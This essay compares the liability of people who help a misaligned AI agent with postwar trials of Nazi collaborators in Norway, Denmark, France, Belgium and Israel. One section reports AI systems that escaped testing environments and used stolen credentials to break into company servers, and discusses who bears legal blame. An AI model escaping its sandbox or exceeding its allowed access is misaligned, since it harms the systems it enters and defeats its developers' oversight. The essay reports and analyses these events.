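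The AI itself is never liable. Counting it as a fourth party gives 20 outcomes, and Krook finds clear liability in one of them. In ten, the party would be liable given the right knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the other nine it is not liable. Five of those nine outcomes are for the AI, which no prosecutor could have charged, so including it makes the gap in liability look wider than it is.

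The column for hired workers is more useful than the tally. Their liability always depends on whether they knew what they were helping with. A worker who knew is the only person a court could convict when a misaligned agent acts on its own. If the user is anonymous, the worker may also be the only person the police can find.

### The innocent agent

English law has long used the term "innocent agent" for someone whom another person uses to commit a crime without her knowledge. In *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband, but not the wife, of murder.

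Krook applies this to an AI agent that splits the preparations for a terrorist attack into separate errands and gives each one to a different worker. Each errand is legal and looks innocuous. None of the workers would be guilty. An honest mistake, such as believing that the client's business was lawful, can protect a worker just as complete ignorance can.

A worker's ignorance no longer protects her once she knows enough about the crime. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), Lord Goddard held that an accessory must at least know the essential matters that constitute the offence. Courts can also treat a worker as knowing if she suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking about it. This knowledge requirement is close to the line between a helper and an AI accomplice, so present law would already classify most people about right.

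The doctrine moves responsibility from the person who carried out the act to the person who arranged it, who in the apple case was Saunders. If a misaligned AI arranged the workers' errands, responsibility moves to the AI, which no court can try, so the doctrine provides no one else to blame in the workers' place.

People may also agree to help with a small crime and find that the AI has committed a large one. Krook relies on *Chan Wing-siu* (1985), under which an accomplice could be guilty of a further crime if he had foreseen it as a possibility. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intent. Someone who helps an AI with a fraud while realising that it might do something much worse is therefore in less legal danger than Krook's account implies.

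### Should a worker who knew nothing be liable?

Krook would close the gap by making more humans answerable. He rejects punishing AI systems themselves, partly because it is unclear what a court would punish. If it banned one copy of an agent, the user could open a new chat window and start again. Banning the whole model would penalise the copies that had done nothing wrong.

He favours strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for developers whose agents cause systemic harm. He also wants courts to infer a company's state of mind from its policies and working practices, so that it could not escape liability merely because no individual manager intended a crime. For users, he discusses an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards. He also suggests a law modelled on the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable for harm it does after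 escaping. He concedes that, in practice, a user's liability would probably still depend on whether they had reason to think the agent dangerous.

Krook's view of hired workers is less settled. In his introduction and conclusion, he names intent, recklessness and strict liability as ways of holding users and workers directly responsible, and proposes strict liability for both where the risks are common knowledge. In his discussion of workers, he is milder, keeping the knowledge test for crimes and expecting a duty of care to develop alongside it. A worker who accepted a huge money transfer on an agent's instructions without checking anything would be negligent, and courts could expect more of workers as the public learned more about the risks.

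The duty of care seems reasonable, but strict criminal liability for a worker who knew nothing does not. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to American law for practitioners, explains that criminal law generally reserves punishment for people who deliberately did something wrong. Offences that require no guilty state of mind are rare. The usual argument for making an exception is deterrence. A chemical company that must pay for any leak, whoever was at fault, has a reason to build a safer plant. But if every errand a courier runs looks innocuous, as in Krook's own example, no amount of care would reveal the plot, and she could avoid punishment only by refusing ordinary work.

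Limiting strict liability to commonly known risks does not justify it. A worker who ignored a risk that everyone knew about was careless, so a duty of care would already cover her. The only other people strict liability would cover are those who were careful but unlucky.

Strict liability is also dangerous in practice because, as Krook himself observes, the police may have a strong incentive to hold workers responsible when no one else can be identified. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver instead. That driver was at fault for watching a streaming device, but strict liability would let prosecutors charge someone who had not been careless.

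### Accomplices of something that isn't a person

The law may not cover some people who knowingly help a misaligned AI. It does cover anyone who personally commits a crime, even if an AI told them to. Two people who agree with each other to commit a crime for an AI can also be guilty of conspiracy.

The hard case is a person who acts alone and whose own acts would otherwise be legal. For example, a technician might keep paying for the servers on which an AI system runs, knowing that it is using them to break into other companies' computers. He hasn't broken into anything himself, so a prosecutor would have to convict him as an accomplice, which normally means tying his guilt to someone else's crime or to an intention they shared. The AI is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind in the law's sense, so his lawyer could argue that there was no crime for him to assist and nobody for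 him to conspire with.

Krook does not see this as an obstacle, because English courts can convict an accessory even when the principal (the person who carries out the crime) goes free. He may be right, but his cases involve human principals who lacked the necessary knowledge or intent, and it is uncertain whether judges would extend the rule to software. A prosecutor might do better to call the AI the technician's instrument, as the wife was for Saunders, which would make the technician the principal. That argument is fairly strong if he told the system what to do, but much weaker if he was following its instructions.

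Under American law, according to Just Security, aiding a crime generally requires an act that furthers it and the purpose of seeing it succeed, and conspiracy requires joining an agreement intending that the crime take place. Knowing about the crime is not enough, even for someone who keeps providing a service the criminals use.

Two prosecutions show how much it matters whether a company gives lawbreakers its ordinary service or helps them hide what they are doing. In 2014 the Justice Department charged the delivery company FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that it had continued despite repeated warnings from federal agencies. FedEx had treated the pharmacies much as it treated other customers, and the department dropped the case four days into the trial. At Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, staff had edited the advertisements to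 disguise what was on sale and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's own rules. Two of its managers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. The charge was not technically aiding, but it required an intent similar to the one aiding requires.

The technician looks more like FedEx if he gives the AI exactly what he gives every client, and more like Backpage if he shows it how to avoid detection. The comparison is imperfect because both cases concerned businesses with many customers. A believer or devotee wants the AI to succeed, so a prosecutor could prove purpose from what he wrote to his friends. Oddly, an opportunist who did the same things but cared only about his fee might escape liability. English law, which requires an intention to assist and knowledge of the essential facts, seems less likely to treat the two differently.

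### The break-ins of 2026

None of this has really been tested, although AI systems have now done the kind of thing a person might knowingly help with. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. The system was looking for information it needed for a task. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed break-ins by their own models. In early August, Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was quite sure who would be liable.

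*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press report of 24 September, explained why prosecutors would struggle to hold the companies responsible for their systems' hacks. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation, and there was no sign that the companies had told their systems to do so. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that made it. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers, with some hesitation, to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, suggested that his bureau should pursue people who build such models to commit crimes.

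The companies' critics found this unsatisfying. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the law professor Paul Ohm, who told a Senate hearing that accounts of the Hugging Face incident would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, argued that only the first company could plead ignorance, because after several incidents everyone knew what these systems might do. That is a good argument for negligence or recklessness, but a weaker one for showing that a company knew about a particular break-in. Leonard Bailey, who once ran the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the Act as it stood.

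Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. A Taiwanese report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, summarised the bill's terms. An operator would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The summary does not mention people whom an agent hires or wins over. A technician who keeps a rogue system running might count as its operator, depending on how the final text defines the word.

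The states have moved faster, and they too have acted against companies. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' hacking. The complaint accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). Two days later, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other, unnamed AI companies over what she called the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue agents. Such an investigation need not lead to charges, as *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (Claims Journal, 2026) notes.

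All these disputes concern what a company owes for a system it failed to control. News coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to include any case of someone knowingly helping an AI act against its developers, though one may have escaped notice. The closest case is the October arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI accuses of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reported that the criminal complaint does not explain what he meant to do with the recordings. Nothing in the report suggests he was acting for an AI, and OpenAI said it had used its own models to help trace the device to him.

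## How postwar courts ranked offences and penalties

Norway is the best case for studying how postwar courts ranked collaborators, because its government wrote most of the rules during the war and its statisticians later tallied the courts' decisions.

The Norwegian king and government escaped to London after the German invasion of April 1940. With the ordinary legislative process out of action, they made law by provisional decree. (Whether those decrees were valid law became one of the main disputes about the trials.)

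### What the Norwegian decrees made criminal

Norway's Criminal Code of 1902 already covered treason. Section 86 applied to anyone who unlawfully helped the enemy in word or deed, and normally carried a sentence of at least three years. Section 98 applied to anyone who helped change the constitution by illegal means. In October 1941 the government in exile added the death penalty, which until then had existed only in military law, and allowed courts to take away a traitor's civil rights for life.

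In January 1942 a further decree made it a crime to belong to Quisling's party, Nasjonal Samling (NS). Prosecutors had to prove only membership, not that the defendant had done anything for the party.

The most important decree, the Treason Decree of December 1944, came largely from lawyers in the resistance. Norway's official statistics on the trials, Statistisk Sentralbyrå's *Statistikk over landssvik 1940-1945* (1954), list its four offences, none of which could bring more than three years in prison or forced labour:

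- Membership covered anyone who had belonged to NS or an organisation attached to it after 8 April 1940, or had applied or agreed to join.
- Support covered people who had helped such an organisation, or its criminal projects, in some other way.
- Economic treason covered people who had done business for the enemy in an improper manner.
- Active treason covered any other act that broke the treason chapters of the civil or military code, such as informing or fighting for Germany.

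Punishing people for party membership needed some justification, since NS had been an ordinary legal party before the war. In August 1945 the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to four, that membership alone amounted to helping the enemy under section 86. The law professor Johannes Andenæs set out both sides in *Rettsoppgjøret i Norge* while the trials were still under way. The majority thought that NS had changed its character in 1940. Quisling had tried to cancel the mobilisation during his coup, and on 25 September the Germans banned all the other parties. In their view, anyone who supported NS after that indirectly supported Germany. The minority thought that paying a subscription was too remotely connected to what the party's leaders did.

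The majority's argument works best for people who joined after September 1940, as most members did, because the party's role was plain by then. The party's main organisation grew from about 7,000 members in October 1940 to more than 43,000 at the start of 1944. The argument would not have worked in Denmark, where the local Nazi party never shared in government and ordinary membership was not a crime.

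The Norwegian offence covered active and passive members, but prosecutors and judges treated them differently. According to Andenæs, an ordinary member with no fortune could expect a fine of 500 to 1,000 kroner. He would also lose the vote and the right to serve in the armed forces for ten years. Prosecutors generally let off passive members who had resigned before 1 February 1942, the day Quisling became Minister President, and left most of the party's youth members alone. A member who had worked actively for the party could also face a charge of active treason.

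### From the act to the charge to the penalty

Prosecutors in Norway often chose the charge to fit the penalty they thought an offender deserved. The maximum sentence under the Treason Decree was three years, which was normally the minimum under section 86 of the Code. So when informers had done the same kind of thing, a prosecutor used the decree for one he thought deserved two years and section 86 for one he thought deserved five.

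The table covers the 46,085 people Norway punished, excluding 93 whose offences were not treason. Statistisk Sentralbyrå counted each person once, under the most serious heading that applied.

| Most serious offence | People punished | Prison or forced labour | Fine without prison | Loss of rights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treason under the Criminal Code | 5,091 | 99% | none | none |
| Active treason | 12,711 | 78% | 16% | 5% |
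| Economic treason | 3,355 | 23% | 66% | 11% |
| Support for NS | 2,938 | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Membership only | 21,897 | 5% | 65% | 30% |

The sharp difference between the top and bottom rows is only partly evidence of consistent grading, because the expected sentence helped to decide which row a person went into. The bottom row also contains people who don't belong there. Officials in the chief prosecutor's office checked a sample of defendants who had received more than six months for mere membership, and found that very many had been highly active, running local branches, making propaganda or taking part in raids. A truly passive member was therefore even less likely to go to prison than the 5 per cent figure suggests.

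Death was the highest penalty. Norwegian courts sentenced 30 collaborators to death, all under the Criminal Code. Four received pardons and one died of illness, which leaves 25 executions. The last took place in 1948, as Seemann notes in *Mentalities of War, Mentalities of Peace*.

Below the death penalty, courts sentenced 8,975 people to forced labour and 9,153 to prison. Prosecutors chose between the two mainly by length, asking for prison when they wanted less than eighteen months, and in practice the distinction disappeared. About a quarter of these roughly 18,000 people received more than three years, and 74 received life. A further 20,139 people paid a fine without going to prison, and 7,782 lost some of their civil rights as their only punishment.

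### Loss of civil rights

Before the war, Norwegian courts could take away the vote and public office only in addition to a prison sentence, and always for ten years. Anika Seemann's *The Penalty of 'Loss of Civil Rights' during the Norwegian Treason Trials* traces how the exile government turned this minor penalty into one of its main measures against collaborators. The decree of January 1942 introduced the loss of "public trust" as a penalty in its own right. It covered the rights to vote, serve in the military, work in any occupation that needed a licence, and hold leading posts in companies and associations, and a court had to take away all of them.

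The government had a practical reason to use loss of public trust as a penalty, because tens of thousands of people had joined NS and the prisons could not hold them all. In the justice ministry's opinion, the penalty "hits hard, perhaps just as hard as 3 years' imprisonment", and it saved the cost of a cell. Paul Hartmann, a minister in London, also thought that a visible penalty for people who stayed out of prison would discourage lynching. The 1944 decree added a ban on owning or acquiring land, ships and company shares, and made the full loss of trust compulsory with any prison sentence of more than six months.

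Norway barely used these powers. In August 1945, before any case about civil rights had reached the Supreme Court, the new government made the full loss optional. One of the judges, Edvin Alten, objected that a ban on owning property hurt people very unequally, depending on their wealth and occupation. His colleagues accepted that the ban was lawful but declined to impose it on five NS men, because they did not want the men to find "all roads closed" after prison. In total, 44,406 people lost some of their rights and only 48 lost all.

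Even a partial loss of civil rights could do more harm than intended, because older laws required full rights for pensions, university places and the licences of tradesmen and hotel-keepers. Those laws had affected few people before the war, and Seemann found no sign that the wartime lawmakers had considered them. Parliament later restored the rights in stages.

Seemann argues that the penalty had much of its effect before any court imposed it, by assuring Norwegians that traitors would not escape. This is plausible, and Norway saw little mob violence at the liberation. But it is hard to prove that the threat was the reason, since Norway also returned to lawful government unusually smoothly.

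### Compensation

The 1944 decree also made every NS member jointly liable for all the damage the party had done to the state or to individuals. The Supreme Court upheld this by eight votes to three in the case of Stephanson, a 68-year-old consul general who had mostly been a passive member. The majority saw no need to connect his membership with any particular damage, since he and all the other members had supported a party with unlawful aims.

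By then, however, judges could adjust the sum to a defendant's guilt and means. Of Stephanson's 165,000 kroner, the courts took 75,000 as a fine, 7,000 as unlawful profit and 40,000 as compensation, which left him with 43,000. The office that collected the money did not pursue passive members worth less than 20,000 kroner or active ones worth less than 10,000. Andenæs thought the compensation rule made little difference in most cases, because judges considered the total burden and probably reduced the fine to allow for compensation. He thought the rule's main practical effect was to stop party members from leaving the war with large fortunes.

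### What raised the grade

Courts treated violence against compatriots as the most serious offence. Norwegian courts convicted 124 collaborators of killing as well as treason, and 120 of them were in the top row of the table. But the courts passed only 30 death sentences, so at least three-quarters of those convicted of killing did not receive one. Some of the killings were negligent, and others happened in gunfights with the resistance.

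Norwegian courts could also sentence people to death by firing squad for torture. The Supreme Court's first major case concerned Reidar Haaland, aged 26, who had fought on the Eastern Front before joining the Norwegian state police and then the German security police, where he severely mistreated prisoners. Norway executed him in August 1945.

Denmark's law, consolidated in Justitsministeriet's *Bekendtgørelse af Lov om Tillæg til Borgerlig Straffelov angaaende Forræderi* (1946), lists these distinctions one by one. Courts could impose the death penalty for murder committed to further German interests, and for violence used to extract a confession, even if the victim survived.

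Danish informers faced prison if they had helped to get someone arrested or even exposed him to arrest. They could face death if the victim had died, suffered serious injury, been deported or spent a long time in captivity, or if the informer had intended any of this. An informer who wanted his neighbour deported could therefore be sentenced to death even if the Germans never arrested the neighbour, and so could an informer who wanted only a small reward, if the neighbour died.

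Norway had no such scale for informers. Prosecutors could add a charge of unlawful imprisonment, and courts convicted 717 people of it. But prosecutors often treated the victim's arrest simply as a reason for a longer sentence.

People who bore arms for Germany generally went to prison. When Andenæs wrote, the usual sentence for a Norwegian who had volunteered for the front was four to six years of forced labour. Judges later took a more favourable view of the volunteers' motives and made more allowance for their youth, and the usual sentence for adults fell to three or four years.

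Denmark punished policing at home for the occupier more severely than fighting abroad. Enlisting in the German forces normally carried at least two years in prison, and serving in a corps that worked with the occupier against Danish citizens carried at least four. On 19 September 1944 the Germans dissolved the regular Danish police, and they set up the Hipo corps as an auxiliary force in its place. Anyone who did police work in Hipo or a similar body after that date faced death or at least ten years in prison. People who joined after the dissolution could hardly have thought they were signing up for ordinary police work.

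Courts treated offences by people in high office as more serious, partly because leaders had more power and partly because they made the cause look respectable. Norway's Supreme Court held that ordinary NS membership was usually enough for a conviction under section 98, but prosecutors used that charge mostly against prominent politicians. Denmark punished the Nazi party's top leaders even if they had only failed to oppose the party's cooperation with the Germans, which was not a crime for ordinary members.

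Courts could hold even a prewar position against a defendant. The first court to try Stephanson gave him a harsh sentence partly because his education and former standing would have made NS look more legitimate. This fits evidence from the veterans of Verdun, which suggested that respected people made collaboration easier for others to defend. The Danish test for lower-ranking officials was whether they had given the occupier substantial help that nobody had asked for and that their instructions did not require.

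Countries differed most in how they treated party membership. Norway made it a crime in itself, while Denmark disregarded it unless the member had led the party. Membership was attractive to prosecutors with tens of thousands of cases because they could easily prove it from a card index. It is much less useful as a guide to harm. Nearly a quarter of the people liable for active treason in Norway had never belonged to the party.

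### How economic collaborators fared

Profit was the hardest feature to grade, since almost every business in an occupied country had dealt with the occupier somehow. Norway's decree covered only "improper" conduct, which generally meant that the businessman had approached the Germans first, worked in close understanding with them, or tried to speed up or expand the work without being forced to. Denmark excluded ordinary wage labour and normal trade, but punished contractors and suppliers who had shown especially offensive initiative or had used their pro-German politics to win orders. Under either rule, a manufacturer who volunteered to build tanks would be in much more trouble than one who reluctantly filled an order.

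Norway treated economic collaboration fairly mildly. The authorities investigated about 16,400 economic cases, but only 3,887 people were punished for economic treason, including those who had also committed worse offences. Across all types of offence, about half of investigations ended in punishment. Two-thirds of those in the table's economic row paid a fine and stayed out of prison. Some fines were very large, with the highest between 2 and 5 million kroner.

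Even these figures overstate how many profiteers the courts dealt with. More than half of the women in the group were under 25, and Statistisk Sentralbyrå found that the courts had wrongly classed many of these young women as profiteers when they had only taken jobs with the Germans.

Norwegian courts were more likely to imprison people who had supported NS, often with money, than people who had profited from the enemy. Timing explains at least part of this difference, so it is not clear evidence that judges thought loyalty to the party worse than greed. The economic cases were complicated, and prosecutors held many of them back until the Supreme Court had decided important test cases in the autumn of 1946. At the start of 1947, about three-quarters of the men in the economic cases were still waiting, compared with about a quarter of those charged only with membership. By the time the economic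 cases came to court, sentences for most offences had become shorter, and towards the end judges treated profiting from the enemy and supporting NS much alike.

The Belgian government narrowed the offence by decree in May 1945. Conway (1997), in *Justice in Post-War Belgium*, describes how the decree limited prosecution to people who had worked wholeheartedly for the German cause and exempted those who had tried to resist German orders. It also barred investigations from holding up the recovery of industry and farming. Leading industrialists had lobbied for an end to the inquiries, arguing that they had saved jobs and prevented starvation by keeping their factories open.

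This argument had some merit, and the old law had produced far more files than anyone could handle. But very few major industrialists were ever held to account, while many defendants came from the poorest parts of society. Belgians complained that the courts were punishing the *lampistes*, the small fry, and letting the powerful go. On Conway's evidence, they were largely right about big business, although the leading political collaborators were tried and received harsh sentences.

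### National indignity in France

French lawmakers needed a proportionate way to punish minor collaborators, a problem that Norway had partly created for itself. Treason under the French penal code could carry the death penalty, which was far too harsh for a shopkeeper who had joined a fascist party and gone to its meetings, but acquitting him also seemed wrong. In August 1944 de Gaulle's provisional government therefore created a new offence, national indignity, that was less serious than treason.

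The offence covered anyone who, after 16 June 1940, had knowingly helped Germany or its allies, directly or indirectly, or had harmed the unity of the nation or the liberty and equality of the French. The law's examples included serving in a Vichy government, holding a senior post in its propaganda services or its office for Jewish affairs, and publishing work in favour of the enemy or racism. The offence also covered members of the Milice, the PPF and other listed organisations, even if they had taken no active part.

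The penalty was national degradation. A degraded citizen lost the vote and could not hold public office, work as a lawyer, teacher or journalist, or help to run a trade union or a large company. Civic chambers heard cases that involved no more serious offence, courts of justice tried more serious cases of collaboration, and a High Court tried ministers. Nearly 50,000 people received national degradation as their main punishment.

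The French penalty affected a person much as the loss of rights did in Norway, but the offence had a different name. A Norwegian who had only paid his party subscription was convicted as a traitor, because every offence in the decree was a form of treason. Seemann describes how such people were sometimes treated in 1945. Workers went on strike to keep former NS members out, neighbours shunned their families, and one housing company asked the government for a way to evict them. In France, someone who had done no more than pay a party subscription was declared unworthy of full citizenship. His neighbours may not have cared about the distinction, but at least the law did not put him in the same class as an informer or a torturer.

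A lesser offence also has a drawback, because it makes it easy to punish more people. If treason is the only possible charge, a prosecutor with weak evidence may drop the case. If he can charge indignity instead, he can seek a lighter penalty and will probably get it. Seemann notes that France widened the penalty several times after the liberation, partly because the resistance wanted to remove Vichy's supporters from public life. Norway was narrowing its own version during the same period.

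### Comparing the countries

The Norwegian totals below come from Statistisk Sentralbyrå, and the numbers of Belgian files and executions come from Conway. *Belgian and Dutch Purges after World War II Compared* (Huyse, 2009) gives the Belgian and Dutch totals for punishments and prison sentences. The other figures are commonly quoted approximations that leave out killings without trial.

| Country | Files or suspects | Punished | Sent to prison | Prison sentences per 100,000 people | Executed |
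|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 92,805 | 46,085 | 18,000 | 633 | 25 |
| Belgium | 405,067 | 80,000 | 48,000 | 596 | 242 |
| Netherlands | 425,000 | 110,000 | 51,000 | 419 | 40 |
| Denmark | 40,000 | 13,500 | almost all | 374 | 46 |
| France | over 300,000 | 95,000 | 38,000 | 94 | just under 800 |

Seemann (2024), in *Correlation*, calls the scope of the Norwegian trials unparalleled, but that depends on the measure. Norway investigated 3.2 per cent of its population, whereas Belgium's files equal nearly 5 per cent of its population, if each file concerned a different person. Norway punished a larger share, about 1.6 per cent compared with about 1 per cent in Belgium. But nearly half of those punished in Norway had committed no offence except membership, and Belgium carried out almost ten times as many executions. Norway's trials had the widest reach in western Europe, but it would be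 misleading to call Norway the harshest country.

Published totals for the same country also differ, often because they cover different stages of prosecution. A figure of 92,805 for Norway includes some 37,000 cases that prosecutors dropped for lack of evidence, about 5,500 in which they waived prosecution, and 1,375 acquittals. The statisticians counted individuals and found that 46,085 received a penalty. The chief prosecutor's tallies imply about 49,000, because his office added up rough summary returns.

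Many punishments did not come from a court. In Norway, about 27,000 of the 46,000 people whom historians often describe as sentenced by courts had instead accepted a penalty that a prosecutor proposed in writing. After 1946, such a penalty could include up to a year in prison. In Belgium, Conway reports 57,254 prosecutions, while Huyse reports 80,000 people punished. Huyse's figure covers every form of official punishment, including the loss of rights, which Belgium could impose by administrative order as well as by trial.

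Some discrepancies are harder to explain. The usually cited Dutch rate of 419 prison sentences per 100,000 people implies fewer than 40,000 prisoners, well short of Huyse's 51,000. The Danish rate implies slightly more prisoners than the 13,500 people Denmark reportedly punished. Small differences between countries in the table are therefore unreliable.

Execution counts vary with the courts and nationalities included. Adding French military courts roughly doubles the French figure to about 1,500. Some accounts give 37 executions for Norway because they include foreign war criminals. No court total includes the people whom crowds and resistance groups killed on their own authority. Elster (2006), in *Retribution*, puts these at around 10,000 in France. Thousands of French collaborators therefore died before any court could grade their offences. They are not counted in prison sentences, the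 usual measure, by which France looks the most lenient country in the table.

### The five categories of denazification

The most explicit ladder of guilt came from the Allies, who were judging Germans and not collaborators. In October 1946 the four occupying powers issued Control Council Directive 38, which sorted people into five categories:

- Major offenders included leading Nazis and people who had committed crimes against the regime's victims. They could face death for a specific war crime, and otherwise up to ten years in prison or internment, with the loss of their property, pension and vote.
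- Offenders were activists, militarists and profiteers. They too could face up to ten years.
- Lesser offenders were people who would have ranked higher but deserved leniency, for instance because of their youth. They went on probation, usually for two or three years, and could not run a business or teach during that time.
- Followers had supported the regime in name or in minor ways. They might have to report to the police, pay into a reparations fund or give up standing for office.
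- Exonerated persons had belonged to a Nazi organisation on paper, but had actively resisted the regime and suffered for it. They received no penalty.

This ranking differs from the Norwegian one in useful ways. It put profiteers on the same level as political activists, so acting from greed was initially treated as seriously as acting from conviction. It also gave passive party members their own category, "follower", so staying passive was not enough to be judged completely innocent.

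Tribunals in the western zones had clear categories but rarely used the most serious one. They dealt with more than 3.6 million people and classed fewer than 2,000 as major offenders. They classed about a million as followers, a label they came to use for almost anyone whose case was awkward.

Unlike Norwegians who joined NS, Germans who joined the Nazi party had not betrayed their country to a foreign power. They had supported their own government, so Directive 38 had to rank people by what they had contributed to a criminal system, without relying on treason. This could make it a better guide than Norwegian law for judging people who serve a misaligned AI, since such an AI need not be foreign to anybody.

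### Jaspers and blame without punishment

Both rankings are based on the idea that a guiltier person should receive a heavier penalty. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had lost his university post under the Nazis, thought this left out most of what people meant by guilt. In lectures at Heidelberg in the winter of 1945–46, published as *The Question of German Guilt*, he distinguished four kinds of guilt, each with its own judge.

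Jaspers distinguished four kinds of guilt. Criminal guilt comes from breaking a clear law, and a court decides it on evidence. Political guilt belongs to all the citizens of a state, because they share responsibility for how it governs them. The victor decides the consequences, and citizens may have to pay reparations or lose political power even if they personally did nothing wrong. Moral guilt is what a person bears for his own acts, including those done under orders, and only his conscience and the people close to him can judge it. Metaphysical guilt comes from a human solidarity that makes each person responsible for injustice in the world, above all for crimes committed in his presence or with his knowledge. Someone who survived while others were murdered may feel it even if he could have done nothing except die with them. Jaspers thought only God could judge it.

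In the Stephanson case, making a man pay for damage that nobody could trace to him is hard to defend as criminal punishment. Under this division, it makes more sense as something like political liability, although it fell on party members rather than all citizens. On this view, Norway could have made passive members help pay for what NS had done without also convicting them of treason. The dissenting judges would probably still have objected, since they thought the rule also broke the ordinary principles of compensation.

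Jaspers's scheme is less useful for deciding how much punishment someone deserves. It does not rank the informer against the profiteer, since both might be criminally and morally guilty. But it explains why someone who was acquitted or never prosecuted may still have done wrong. A clerk who suspected what his lists of names were for and avoided asking might have broken no law that a court could apply. Jaspers would still have expected him to answer to his conscience and to the friends who knew what he had done.

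## Which excuses counted

A policeman who had arrested people for the Germans could defend himself in two ways after the war. He could offer a justification, in the sense of Elster's *Wrongdoers*, arguing that the arrests were morally required. Or he could offer an excuse, admitting that the arrests were wrong but arguing that he deserved little or no blame. If his justification is that he arrested ten people to save a hundred, he has to show that there were a hundred people to save. But a court can excuse him because an officer threatened to shoot him, even if the arrests did no good.

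Defendants mostly pleaded duress, ignorance, the prevention of something worse, or obedience. Duress and ignorance are excuses, while preventing something worse is a justification. Obedience is a justification if the official had a duty to obey, and an excuse if he only believed he had one.

### Duress

Almost everyone in occupied Europe had some reason to be afraid, so courts needed to know how grave and immediate a threat had been. American judges at Nuremberg addressed this in 1948, when they convicted commanders of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS squads that shot Jews and others in the occupied Soviet Union. In a passage reproduced by the Mazal Library, the judges held that no law requires an innocent man to die or suffer serious harm to avoid committing a crime he condemns. But the threat had to be "imminent, real, and inevitable". A man forced at gunpoint to pull a lethal lever would clearly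 qualify, though the danger did not have to be that immediate.

The commanders could not show any such threat. Christopher Browning observed in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that no defendant in hundreds of postwar trials had documented a case in which someone was severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians, though defendants said such punishment was inevitable.

Israel had to apply the plea to people who had lived under a real threat of death. Its parliament passed the *Nazis and Nazi Collaborators (Punishment) Law* (1950) largely with Jewish collaborators in mind. One member admitted that the Nazis would not be coming soon, according to Ynetnews' *Inside Europe's Jewish displaced persons camps*. Most defendants had been kapos (prisoners whom the SS put in charge of other prisoners) or members of the Jewish police in the ghettos. *A Prisoner, Legislator, and Jurist* (Dori Deston and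 Porat, 2023) points out that they were Holocaust survivors themselves.

The law replaced several ordinary criminal defences with two narrower ones, open only to people who had belonged to a persecuted group. A court had to release a defendant who had acted to save himself from immediate death, provided he had done his best to avert the consequences. It also had to release a defendant who had meant to prevent something worse and had succeeded. Neither defence applied to murder, war crimes or crimes against humanity. A defendant who did not qualify for either defence could still ask for a lighter sentence, for example if he had been under serious pressure and had tried to limit the harm.

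Requiring a defendant to do his best is valuable because it separates what the threat made him do from what he did beyond that. Porat (2019), in *How Israel's Justice System Dealt With Alleged Jewish Collaborators in Concentration Camps*, describes testimony that a kapo beat inmates viciously even when no German was in sight. Fear of losing her post might explain some of her conduct, but it can hardly excuse beatings when nobody was there to demand them.

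Whether duress can ever excuse killing innocent people is still disputed. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped shoot prisoners from Srebrenica in July 1995. He said he was told to hand over his rifle and line up with the victims when he objected. According to *Erdemovic case* (1997), a press release from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the majority held that duress was not a complete defence for a soldier who had killed innocent people. The vote was three to two, IWPR reported, and the dissenting judges, Antonio Cassese and Ninian Stephen, would have allowed the defence under strict conditions.

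The dissenters seem to have had the better argument for a case like the one Erdemović described, in which refusing would have led to his own death without saving the prisoners. But the majority's rule still allowed the threat to reduce his punishment. He eventually received five years, half his original sentence.

### The kapo trials and Hirsch Barenblat

Israeli courts became much more lenient towards Jewish functionaries, although the wording of the defences stayed the same. In the first year and a half, according to Porat, district courts sentenced six former kapos to an average of almost five years in prison, and a seventh, Yehezkel Jungster, to death. The prosecutors, who had apparently never expected a death sentence, hurriedly changed their other indictments to prevent another. The Supreme Court overturned Jungster's death sentence. From 1958, prosecutors charged only functionaries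 they believed had shared the Nazis' aims. After 1963, the legal system came to regard functionaries as ordinary victims.

The case of Hirsch Barenblat, a conductor at the Israeli Opera, best shows this change. History Today's *Kapo Trials* recounts that it began at a kibbutz concert in September 1960, when someone in the audience shouted "Kapo! Nazi! Murderer!" at him. During the war he had been deputy commander and then commander of the Jewish police in Będzin, a Polish town. A district court convicted him on five counts, but the Supreme Court of Israel acquitted him on all of them in May 1964, in *Berenblat v. Attorney General*.

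The gravest charge was that he had dragged children from their hiding place in an orphanage and handed them to the Germans. Porat recalls that such testimony made him think these men deserved punishment. But the conviction rested on one witness, speaking more than twenty years later, and none of the books and diaries about Będzin mentioned the incident. The Supreme Court judges accepted that the witness was sincere but thought it unsafe to rely on him.

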